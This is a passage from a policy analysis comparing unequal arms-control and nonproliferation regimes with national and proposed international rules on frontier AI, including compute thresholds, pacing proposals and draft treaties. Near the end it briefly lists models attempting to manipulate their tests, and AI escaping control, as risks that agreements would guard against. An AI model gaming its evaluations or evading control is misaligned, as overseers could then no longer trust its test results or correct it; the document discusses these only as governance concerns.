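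### How inequality changes form

When incumbents make concessions, the rules usually remain unequal. Fehl found that in arms control, one form of inequality tends to replace or supplement another. States make these changes as the balance of power and ideas about acceptable rules shift, but existing institutions limit what they can change. Fehl found no support for the common claim that arms control has recently become more unequal.

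Fehl counts informality as a separate kind of inequality, alongside hierarchies and exclusive clubs. The missile regime is both informal and exclusive. Because it has no treaty, the United States could reinterpret the rule on drones after the other partners had declined to change it. Even the 1997 landmine ban, which some admirers celebrated as a victory over the great powers, was partly exclusive. Its supporters succeeded by leaving likely opponents out of the talks, which Fehl considers less egalitarian than the earlier negotiations on conventional weapons.

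The pattern extends beyond arms control. Developing countries won the Doha Declaration on medicines, but the United States then obtained stricter terms from several of them separately. The United States also withdrew its chip rule, which had sorted countries into three groups, then made separate deals with Gulf companies and imposed licence requirements on five more countries. The ozone treaty is an exception, because every member's limit on CFCs eventually fell to zero. Fehl's study explains why institutions are unequal but not why particular governments tolerate them, so it cannot show when an excluded state will comply.

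### Weaker states' votes on arms control

*Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* (Risse 2025) examines individual governments' attitudes to arms control. Risse read 1,178 arms control resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted after the Cold War, and judged whether each would strengthen or weaken arms control and whether other disputes might have driven the voting. Risse then scored each country's votes by how much they supported arms control, and used regressions to test whether countries scored lower if they had a military rival among seven major powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The regressions controlled for wealth, democracy, alliances, nuclear weapons and other factors.

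Weaker states with a major-power rival supported arms control less than other weaker states did. Risse (2022) reports results from 159,423 votes in *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, a thesis containing an earlier version of the study. The results imply that a weaker state with such a rival voted one step less favourably, for example by abstaining instead of voting yes, on about two resolutions in every hundred. Major powers showed no significant drop in support when their rival was another major power, and they supported arms control more, by about six or seven votes in a hundred, when their rival was a weaker state.

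Risse argues that major powers shape agreements to restrict their weaker rivals while protecting their own weapons. Rival major powers can block each other's attempts to do this. Risse quotes North Korea's objection to the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on weapons exports: "There is no balance between the interests of exporters and those of importers".

The effect is small, although most resolutions pass so easily that changing one vote in a hundred can move a country five or six places in Risse's ranking. UN votes also have few consequences for the governments that cast them, and they do not show whether a state will obey a treaty. But fairness alone cannot explain why weak states with a major-power rival vote differently from other weak states, because inequality between strong and weak affects them all.

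### Power against fairness

The power explanation is that excluded states comply when incumbents can punish them, pay them or withhold what they need, and that they win better terms when they can withhold something in return. The fairness explanation is that governments cooperate less on terms they consider unjust, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

Power explains more of the cases in the table. Japan accepted a smaller fleet when it expected to lose a shipbuilding race, and India got its nuclear exemption when the United States wanted a partner against China. But this explanation is hard to disprove, because after a weak state wins, an observer can usually find some leverage to credit. South Africa's victory over the drug companies in 2001 is harder to explain this way, since the country controlled nothing the companies badly needed. The companies gave way under public pressure.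 Beliefs about fairness probably mattered a good deal in that case, but many of the people who held them lived in the incumbent countries, where they could embarrass a company or a presidential candidate.

Fairness may also help an unequal regime survive. PONARS Eurasia points out that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons violates the equality of sovereign states, which most international norms reinforce. Many states accepted the norm anyway. Fehl (2015), in *Understanding the Puzzle of Unequal Recognition*, argues that the NPT denied most members an equal right to the weapon but met other demands, including a part in the negotiations and respect for national identities and achievements. If so, Sweden and Mexico gained something by helping to write the disarmament article, even though the article was weak.

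The statistical evidence that fairness matters is mixed. *Bargaining over Weapons* examines twenty arms control negotiations, ten between two parties and ten among many. Fair procedures had a strong effect on results in the two-party talks, though five of those talks accounted for most of it. They did not have a strong effect in the larger talks, which more closely resemble the NPT. Druckman and Albin studied peace agreements and found that equal terms reduced how much difficult conditions harmed an agreement's durability. But two sides that can both resume fighting are also likely to get equal terms, so those terms may partly reflect a balance of power.

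### What an independent effect of fairness would look like

A government that values fairness for its own sake can be expected to reject some arrangements that would leave it better off. In the Belfer Center brief, Knopf considers this concern for fairness the strongest reason to expect a connection between disarmament and non-proliferation. Resentful states may withhold help in enforcing the NPT even though they don't want anyone else to get the bomb.

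Suppose stricter inspections for everyone would bring a state benefits worth 3 and burdens worth 1. It gives up a net benefit of 2 if it refuses. If it would agree once the five nuclear powers opened their own plants to inspection, even though opening them would make it no safer, then it values fairness at 2 or more. But it could also be refusing as a bargaining tactic. Private records showing that ministers refused without expecting any concession would be better evidence of a concern for fairness than speeches would.

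Symbolic steps should also matter more than their military effect would suggest, if Knopf is right that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the nuclear powers mean to keep some forever. American ratification of the test ban might then win more cooperation than scrapping thousands of old warheads. President Obama's promise in April 2009 to seek a world without nuclear weapons is a rough test, since it did not change any arsenal. Tannenwald credits the speech with setting the stage for a much more successful treaty meeting the following month. The 2010 conference agreed on a plan, but non-aligned members still refused to accept stricter inspections. The speech may therefore have helped produce an agreed text without leading to any new duties.

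In 1934 Japan refused a British offer that was essentially to remove an insult and leave the balance of power alone, which suggests that status was not its main grievance. South Korea's complaint about enrichment suggests that status mattered more there, because the comparison with Japan was a large part of the grievance even though Japan's plants did not reduce South Korea's fuel supply. But South Korea also had a commercial reason to object, since it wanted to sell nuclear technology abroad.

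The NPT has lasted for decades, while the American rule that sorted the world into three groups of chip buyers lasted less than four months. This is surprising because resentment should damage treaties more than export controls. As the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* argues, a treaty regime cannot survive or adapt without its members' assent, whereas a supplier can refuse a sale without the buyer's agreement.

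### The limits of nine episodes

Besides the response, the table lists six characteristics of each episode. Even if each characteristic had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and nine episodes can cover at most nine. No two episodes differ in just one respect, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Pakistan between 1979 and 1990 comes closer to isolating a single difference, because one circumstance changed sharply while the programme continued.

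These cases are also famous because of how they ended. Governments that dropped an idea before anyone noticed left little to study. Hindsight affects the descriptions too, since it is easy to call India useful after learning that it received an exemption. A stricter test would rate each state's usefulness, determination and leverage from documents written before the outcome, and would use cases other than those that suggested the propositions.

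The episodes are also not independent. The United States is an incumbent in all nine, and India appears three times. India also bargained over drug patents and faced a quota on AI chips. After 2005, the United States wanted a partnership with India, which led to the nuclear exemption and helped India join the Missile Technology Control Regime. Treating these as two separate pieces of evidence that useful states get exceptions would count one cause twice.

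## Compute thresholds and other national rules for frontier AI

The nine episodes all concern rules that restrained countries, whereas national AI laws restrain companies, including foreign ones that sell in the country. The newcomer under these laws is therefore often a young company. Several of the laws set a compute threshold. Anyone may train a model above it, but they take on extra duties if they do.

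| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Report serious incidents; larger companies also publish a safety plan |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus tests of the model's novelty and impact | None | Assess and reduce risks, report to the ministry |
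| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours |

A developer with 10,000 advanced chips would reach the European threshold in about a month and the others in nearly ten months. President Biden set the first such threshold by executive order in 2023, also at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order, so the United States has no federal threshold.

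These duties fall first on incumbents, whereas the nuclear treaty put its burden on newcomers. OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably passed the European threshold by March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted its law. By May 2026 more than 30 models had passed it, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance site that cites a count by Epoch AI. Most of the companies above the threshold are American or Chinese, so the EU's rule falls mainly on leading foreign companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, counts the focus on the largest developers as an advantage of thresholds. Training on that scale costs millions of dollars, so the rules spare small companies, universities and individual researchers.

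### Later deadlines for models already on sale

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. A company that released a new model after that date had to comply at once, although the European Commission could not yet punish it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so until then a newcomer's latest model faces enforcement while a rival's model from 2024 does not.

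This is grandfathering, but AI models go out of date much faster than bombs. Companies usually replace their best models within a year or so, and few of the exempt ones will matter by August 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cutoff. Incumbents can extend the exemption slightly, because the Commission's guidelines treat later versions built on the same original training run as the same model.

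In July 2026 the EU changed some of the law's other dates through an amendment called the AI Omnibus. The amendment did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, according to SAIG, a Dutch compliance site that described the agreement before its adoption. The main change delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, which were due on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

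The delay also gives companies sixteen more months to qualify for an exemption with a stand-alone system. A high-risk system that is on the market before its rules begin generally stays exempt until its maker changes the design significantly. The Omnibus clarified that one unit on the market in time is enough to protect later units of the same type, much as one device exploded before 1967 is enough to make a country a nuclear-weapon state under the nuclear treaty.

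A smaller advantage for existing systems has just ended. Since 2 August 2026, new systems in the EU that generate text, images or sound have had to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on sale had until 2 December, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Costs that do not shrink with the company

A small company pays nearly as much as a large one for testers and lawyers. Suppose compliance costs $5 million for each new model and chips rent for $2 an hour. At the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second used earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, so compliance adds 36%. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $139 million, and compliance adds less than 4%. The lower European threshold therefore covers companies for which the same compliance work is a much heavier burden.

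California's revenue test softens this by excusing smaller companies from the fuller duties. The EU has no such test, and its maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it, although the law also requires fines to be proportionate.

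A newcomer can avoid much of the expense by starting from someone else's open-weight model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation to modify the model as was used to train the original.

### A fixed line and a moving frontier

If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln *r* years. If *r* is 3, that is about 2.1 years (2.303 / 1.099). An ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 10²⁵, and one that took 10²⁵ would take 10²⁴, well below the European threshold.

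| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 9-fold | 1.0 year |

The first rate comes from research, cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, that found better methods had the same effect as doubling computation every nine months. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, fits a rate close to threefold a year. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 did better on most standard tests despite falling below the European threshold, which GPT-4 exceeded.

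Ninefold is a guess at the current rate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. METR measured ability rather than training efficiency, but if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold. Newcomers may benefit less than these averages suggest. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the measured progress depends on scale, and that small models had gained far less than researchers had assumed.

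Meanwhile, the leaders' training runs keep growing. Suppose the leader uses 10²⁶ FLOP today and lawmakers set the threshold at that level. After 2.1 years at the 4.5-fold yearly growth used earlier, the leader uses 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Whether the law then covers two newcomers depends on how the threshold has changed, if at all.

| What the threshold does | Level after 2.1 years | Newcomer using 3 × 10²⁵ | Newcomer using 3 × 10²⁶ |
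|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with the computation a given ability needs | 10²⁵ | Covered | Covered |
| Stays fixed | 10²⁶ | Exempt | Covered |
| Rises with the largest training run | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | Exempt | Exempt |

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger it is meant to address. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after the leading developers move on to better models. To keep covering that ability, the threshold has to fall, and it will reach more newcomers every year, including some with little money. If lawmakers worry more about abilities that nobody has seen before, the threshold can rise, because the leading developers will reach those abilities first. A fixed threshold gradually fails at both tasks, since it misses dangerous models trained with less compute and covers models trained with more compute that are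 far behind the leaders.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter that prompts closer examination, and updating it. Neither the EU's threshold nor California's changes automatically. The European Commission can change the EU's without a new law, and can also designate a model below it as a serious risk. In California, a state agency must recommend changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

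### Approval rules and the bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

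Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations to check models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent checkers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally.

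Approval rules can favour incumbents through their timing. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect eighteen months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the leaders would have until July 2028 to train models without meeting its standards, and at recent rates their training runs would grow more than ninefold by then. A newcomer whose model reached the same level in August 2028 would have to put it through tests that the leaders' models had skipped. The leaders would lose this advantage once they needed approval for their next models, but they could sell the old ones and use them for research until then. The commerce secretary could limit the advantage by issuing emergency orders, a power that would begin almost immediately.

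The draft would also let the government require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If a leader scores 100 on some measure of ability, a challenger scores 25, and each may only double its score every year, they will reach 400 and 100 after two years, leaving the challenger still at a quarter of the leader's level. Like Japan's naval ratio, such a rule preserves the existing order. The challenger can catch up if the limit applies only to models more capable than the best already in use. The draft refers to frontier models, which suggests the second reading, but the regulator would have to decide which applies.

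The US government already requires something close to approval for frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect formalises the Trump administration's current practice. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a frontier model with much greater abilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

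*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes a plan that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The leading company could lose the most. Suppose it finishes each new model 90 days before its closest rival and must wait 75 days before using it for research. If the rule exempts models that only match an existing one, the rival can catch up without waiting, and the leader's head start shrinks to 15 days. If every company must wait after each large improvement on its own last model, the gap stays at 90 days. The proposal's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could mean either.

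Researchers expect the wait to delay AI progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, because companies would keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use the same forecasting model, so their agreement only weakly supports either one.

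Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which The Straits Times links to pressure from investors and competitors. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has accused Amodei's plan of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them for their own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

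The first part is right about any company just above a threshold, as the compliance arithmetic shows. The second part is weaker, because a rule that applied only to frontier models would not cover most of those small models.

Another critic, Karpf (2026), notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the call for pacing may be sincere but would also give the leading companies time to catch up with the consequences of their own advances. Such motives are hard to prove or rule out, so the terms that companies ask for are better evidence.

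Those terms are mixed. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to shut out competitors would have little reason to offer either. But in October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), judged that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put the company's business interests first. OpenAI's proposal from earlier in the year has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it defined its thresholds.

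Demand for AI regulation does not come only from incumbents. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, none of which competes with AI developers, signed a letter to the Senate asking for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Incumbents could still shape the details of any rules.

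VandeHei and Allen report another reply to Sacks, that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. This is a reason to regulate more than frontier models, but those who make this reply concede part of his argument, because wider rules would reach the companies least able to afford compliance.

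## Proposed international limits on frontier AI

Most national laws on frontier AI let a company train a model of any size if it accepts extra duties. Some researchers consider this too weak and have proposed international rules. Two of their designs are detailed enough to compare with the older regimes, and both borrow from the NPT. One would ban large training runs everywhere, and the other would keep leading chips from countries that do not regulate frontier AI.

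### A ban that spares existing models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, expects that superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task) would kill everyone if anyone built it with today's methods. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

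| What a developer wants to do | The draft's rule |
|---|---|
| Train a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Train a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Use a model trained before the treaty | Allowed, whatever its size |
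| Train such a model further | Needs approval above 10²² FLOP and banned above 10²³ |

Incumbents would therefore keep models that newcomers may not build. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft exempts them partly because many have open weights and nobody can recall the copies. That reason does not apply to the strongest closed models, which companies run on their own servers. The draft also gives members no access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. A country without a leading developer would have open-weight models and whatever American and Chinese companies chose to sell it.

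This grandfathering would last much longer than the EU's. Models exempt from the European rules soon lose importance because companies replace them, but the draft would ban the replacements. A closed model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could remain among the best in the world for as long as the treaty held, while a newcomer could use only a hundredth of that computation. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, but that treaty made Britain and the United States scrap dozens of ships.

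The incumbents would still give up far more than the five nuclear powers did, since the NPT lets those five keep building weapons. American and Chinese companies would have to stop training larger models and stop most research into better training methods. The draft's designers accept that the United States would lose its technological lead, although the exemption would preserve part of it.

They also wrote that controlling training would be enough only while existing models could not do much AI research. After that, inspectors would also have to control what people used the models for. AI now speeds up research at Anthropic considerably, so a treaty signed today would probably need those controls from the start.

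### What members get and who decides

Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and inspected facility within 120 days. The owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. A cheat with only 16 hidden H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Research is harder to inspect, so American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

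Members would have a presumption of approval when buying AI chips, while outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Members would also need permission to sell outsiders even ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. The 28-nanometre technology dates from about 2011 and is common in cars and household electronics. In Verdier's model, a heavy penalty for staying out lets incumbents offer a smaller reward for joining. The draft's reward is accordingly small, consisting mainly of chips and permission to use them, with no fund or promised amount of computing power.

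The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, and each would have a veto. Together they could add members to the council and amend the treaty for everyone. The treaty's other members could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. This gives excluded states less say than the NPT does, since an NPT amendment needs a majority of the members and binds only those that ratify it. The commentary likens the council to the IAEA's board of governors, but that board has 35 members, most of them from countries without nuclear weapons.

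The two governments would also have unusual protection from the treaty's special inspections. Such an inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consensus, so either government could block one on its own territory. Each would receive all the inspectors' data and run its own intelligence effort, so the two could check on each other in a way that other members could not.

As a last resort, any member could use sabotage or military force to stop a country from building superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and allows the treaty to limit the use of force, for example by forbidding annexation. They cite the 2025 strikes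 on Iran as a precedent. Iran complains that its NPT membership did not protect it from attack, whereas this treaty would authorise some attacks on members in advance.

### Chips in return for regulation

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let training continue at any scale. Its members would sell large quantities of leading chips only to countries certified by a new International AI Agency. To qualify, a country would have to regulate frontier AI to the agency's standards, which might include risk assessments before large training runs and protection against the theft of models. A country that failed to qualify could try again.

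On paper, this discriminates less than the training ban, since it has no cutoff date and every country could qualify. The incumbents would accept the same standards for their own companies, but they would also control the penalty. Belfield says the agreement needs the active participation of only a few chip-producing countries: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If an American company broke the rules, these countries would have to cut off the ally that most of them rely on for defence. Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, and separately proposes that those allies train frontier models together. The countries setting the standards would then run the leading project.

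Excluded states would get access to chips if they qualified. The agency would also have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, modelled on the IAEA's duty to promote nuclear energy. This could include providing training and computing infrastructure, but the proposal sets no amounts. TRIPS also sets no amounts for rich countries' duty to encourage technology transfer, and few of the programmes those countries reported met that duty.

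Belfield would try to catch smugglers by giving each leading chip an identity number and recording its owners in a registry. The registry could start with reports from only six companies, and auditors would check samples. The time a chip takes to answer a signal could also help reveal its location. If someone moved it 8,000 kilometres farther from the auditor, the reply through optical fibre would take at least 80 milliseconds longer. These measures would not detect a country that trained a dangerous model with fewer chips and better software.

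The agreement's penalty for staying out is much narrower than the training ban's. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a leading AI chip, so a country that refused to join could still import ordinary electronics. Belfield expects critics to compare the agreement to the NPT's unfair division of states, and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as countries that might resent it. The reply is that American export controls already divide the world, and the agreement would at least offer a way out. This argument has grown stronger since 2024 because Washington has changed its export conditions so often. But the proposal includes no procedure for changing the agency's standards, so the chip producers could rewrite them as freely as Washington has changed its own.

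### Civilian value and cheaper cheating

States give up more by forgoing AI than they did by forgoing nuclear weapons, because AI also has civilian uses. In Verdier's first example, where the weapon costs 2 to build, a reward of 1 persuades a state to join the regime. If the technology would also bring the state 3 in income, the necessary reward rises to 4. Two rival states would also no longer share an interest in restraint. If both build, their security gains cancel, but each still earns 3 for a cost of 2, compared with zero if neither builds.

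The common interest could return if governments came to believe that the danger of building outweighs the income, or if the treaty let everyone use existing models. If those models supplied 2 of the 3 units of income, the necessary reward would fall from 4 to 2, and both rivals would again do better by holding back. Sharing existing models would help secure compliance, but the draft treaty leaves that decision to their owners.

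Better software makes defection easier every year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold annually, then after two years 16 hidden H100s could do in less than three months what takes them two years today. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into such improvements. They note that one invention, the transformer design behind current language models, may have cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. The ban would burden latecomers heavily, because Chinese companies with too few chips have stayed close to the leaders by using better methods.

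Limits on frontier AI are easier to enforce for now because the chip supply is concentrated. Belfield notes that the items controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. This advantage will shrink if Huawei and SMIC catch up. China would then have to help enforce any limit, and could ask for more in return.

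### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

An AI Frontiers article makes three objections to treating AI like nuclear weapons. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also lacks an input that suppliers can reliably withhold. Finally, its strategic value grows gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. The article instead recommends technical standards modeled on those in civil aviation and telecommunications.

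*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz agrees that the differences are large but argues that the comparison can be useful without a close match. It gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and provides warnings about what will fail. One such warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The draft treaty avoids that mistake with China by giving it an equal veto, but makes the same mistake with all other countries.

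The objection about civilian value is the strongest, as the arithmetic above suggests. The strength of the objection about inputs depends partly on timing, since chips are scarce now but may not be later. The third objection could help negotiators because AI capability, unlike possession of a bomb, is a matter of degree. A treaty could let every country use AI up to the same level, so newcomers would not have to go without it.

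Another difficulty is that the NPT asked the strongest powers to give up little. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager 2024) finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. The Washington Naval Treaty fits this finding because navies could switch to cruisers and aircraft carriers. The paper concludes that a non-proliferation regime combined with rules on use is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. But that precedent is for binding newcomers, so it is weak evidence that the leaders would obey a limit on themselves.

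### When the limits would end

The draft treaty has no expiry date. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This requirement would close a gap in the NPT, which lets a country acquire technology as a member and then leave with it, but it would be much harder to enforce against the United States or China than against Brazil.

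Finke recommends a shorter commitment, of five years, for an agreement that caps training computation. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke imagines an outsider that acquires enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would be free to resume training before the outsider could overtake them.

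That notice period suits incumbents better than newcomers. A country with 100,000 H100s installed could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days once its notice expired, at the speed per chip assumed above for the 16 hidden H100s. A country without a data centre would have to build one first. Japan's two-year notice in 1934 gave its rivals time to prepare, and warships took years to build. For AI, what a departing member does with its chips matters more than the length of the notice.

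The expiry date also favors the leaders. If the cap lapsed, they could start training again almost at once, so newcomers would gain little by threatening to block an extension. The non-nuclear states were in much the same position in 1995, when most of them wanted the NPT to continue. Finke also warns that developers could spend the last years of an agreement preparing for its end.

### Where governments stand

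The American government has resisted international control of AI while using chip exports to press its own terms on other countries. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI, with the United States opposed.

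China has publicly taken the opposite position. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups. The new cooperation organisation that Xi announced in July 2026 appeals to the same audience. Accepting one of only two vetoes over everyone else's training would be hard to reconcile with that principle. But China also denounced the NPT as discriminatory for years before joining it in 1992 as one of the five privileged members, so its objections to an unequal rule may depend on whether the rule favours it.

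In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests a smaller bargain between the two countries. Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the international body that sets standards against money laundering, thinks they could agree on warning signs that would oblige developers to slow down. These might include AI doing much more of the research on AI, or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests. The agreement would need to make cheating easy enough to detect and its consequences serious enough to deter it, but would not need to make it impossible. The triggers would usually restrain the leaders first and newcomers later, as they reached the same points, but other countries would still have no part in choosing them.

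Britain hopes to involve more governments. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. These topics do not include a cap on training. The G20 includes India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Saudi Arabia, so several of the states likely to be excluded would take part in the talks.

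The UN process gives every country a voice but imposes no limits. The scientific panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and governments discuss that evidence at an annual dialogue. Developing countries have mostly asked the UN for computing power, skills, data and a say in the rules. In 2024 more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping them build AI capacity. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked for a $3 billion fund for that purpose. Even if all the money went to H100 chips, it would buy fewer than 100,000 at 2025 prices.

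### Terms that newcomers could accept

An AI treaty could give newcomers a better bargain than the NPT did without letting them build dangerous models. The most direct way would be to limit the incumbents' exempt models. Companies could keep running them only if every member could use them on the same terms, under inspection and with safeguards against misuse. The owners would lose some of their advantage but still have a product to sell. Deleting the closed models would be fairer still, but it would also raise compliance costs for everyone who relied on them.

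A treaty that promises benefits needs to specify their amounts and dates. Belfield mentions, in connection with the AI summits, a French government commission's proposal to set aside 1% of AI investment for computing infrastructure in developing countries. A treaty could adopt a similar fixed share and have an independent auditor check it each year.

The Montreal Protocol made its fund more credible by making developing countries' duties depend on the money. Copying that clause exactly would be dangerous here, because the world could tolerate a few more tonnes of CFCs but not one uncontrolled superintelligence. Instead, incumbents that missed payments could be required to take some of their exempt models out of service until they paid. This would give newcomers leverage without allowing anyone to train a larger model.

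The same protocol offers a model for voting. Permanent changes to the thresholds could require separate majorities of countries with leading developers and countries without them. Scher and colleagues want a small council so it can respond quickly, but their draft already lets the head of the technical body change thresholds for thirty days in an emergency. A wider vote on whether to keep those changes would therefore slow the response very little. But it could make a necessary tightening harder to keep, so the emergency threshold might have to remain in force until members voted it down.

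Scheduled reviews would matter more than those of the NPT if incumbents could lose something they valued at each one. For example, the right to run exempt models could expire every five years unless both incumbents and newcomers voted to renew it, while the ban on larger training runs stayed in place.

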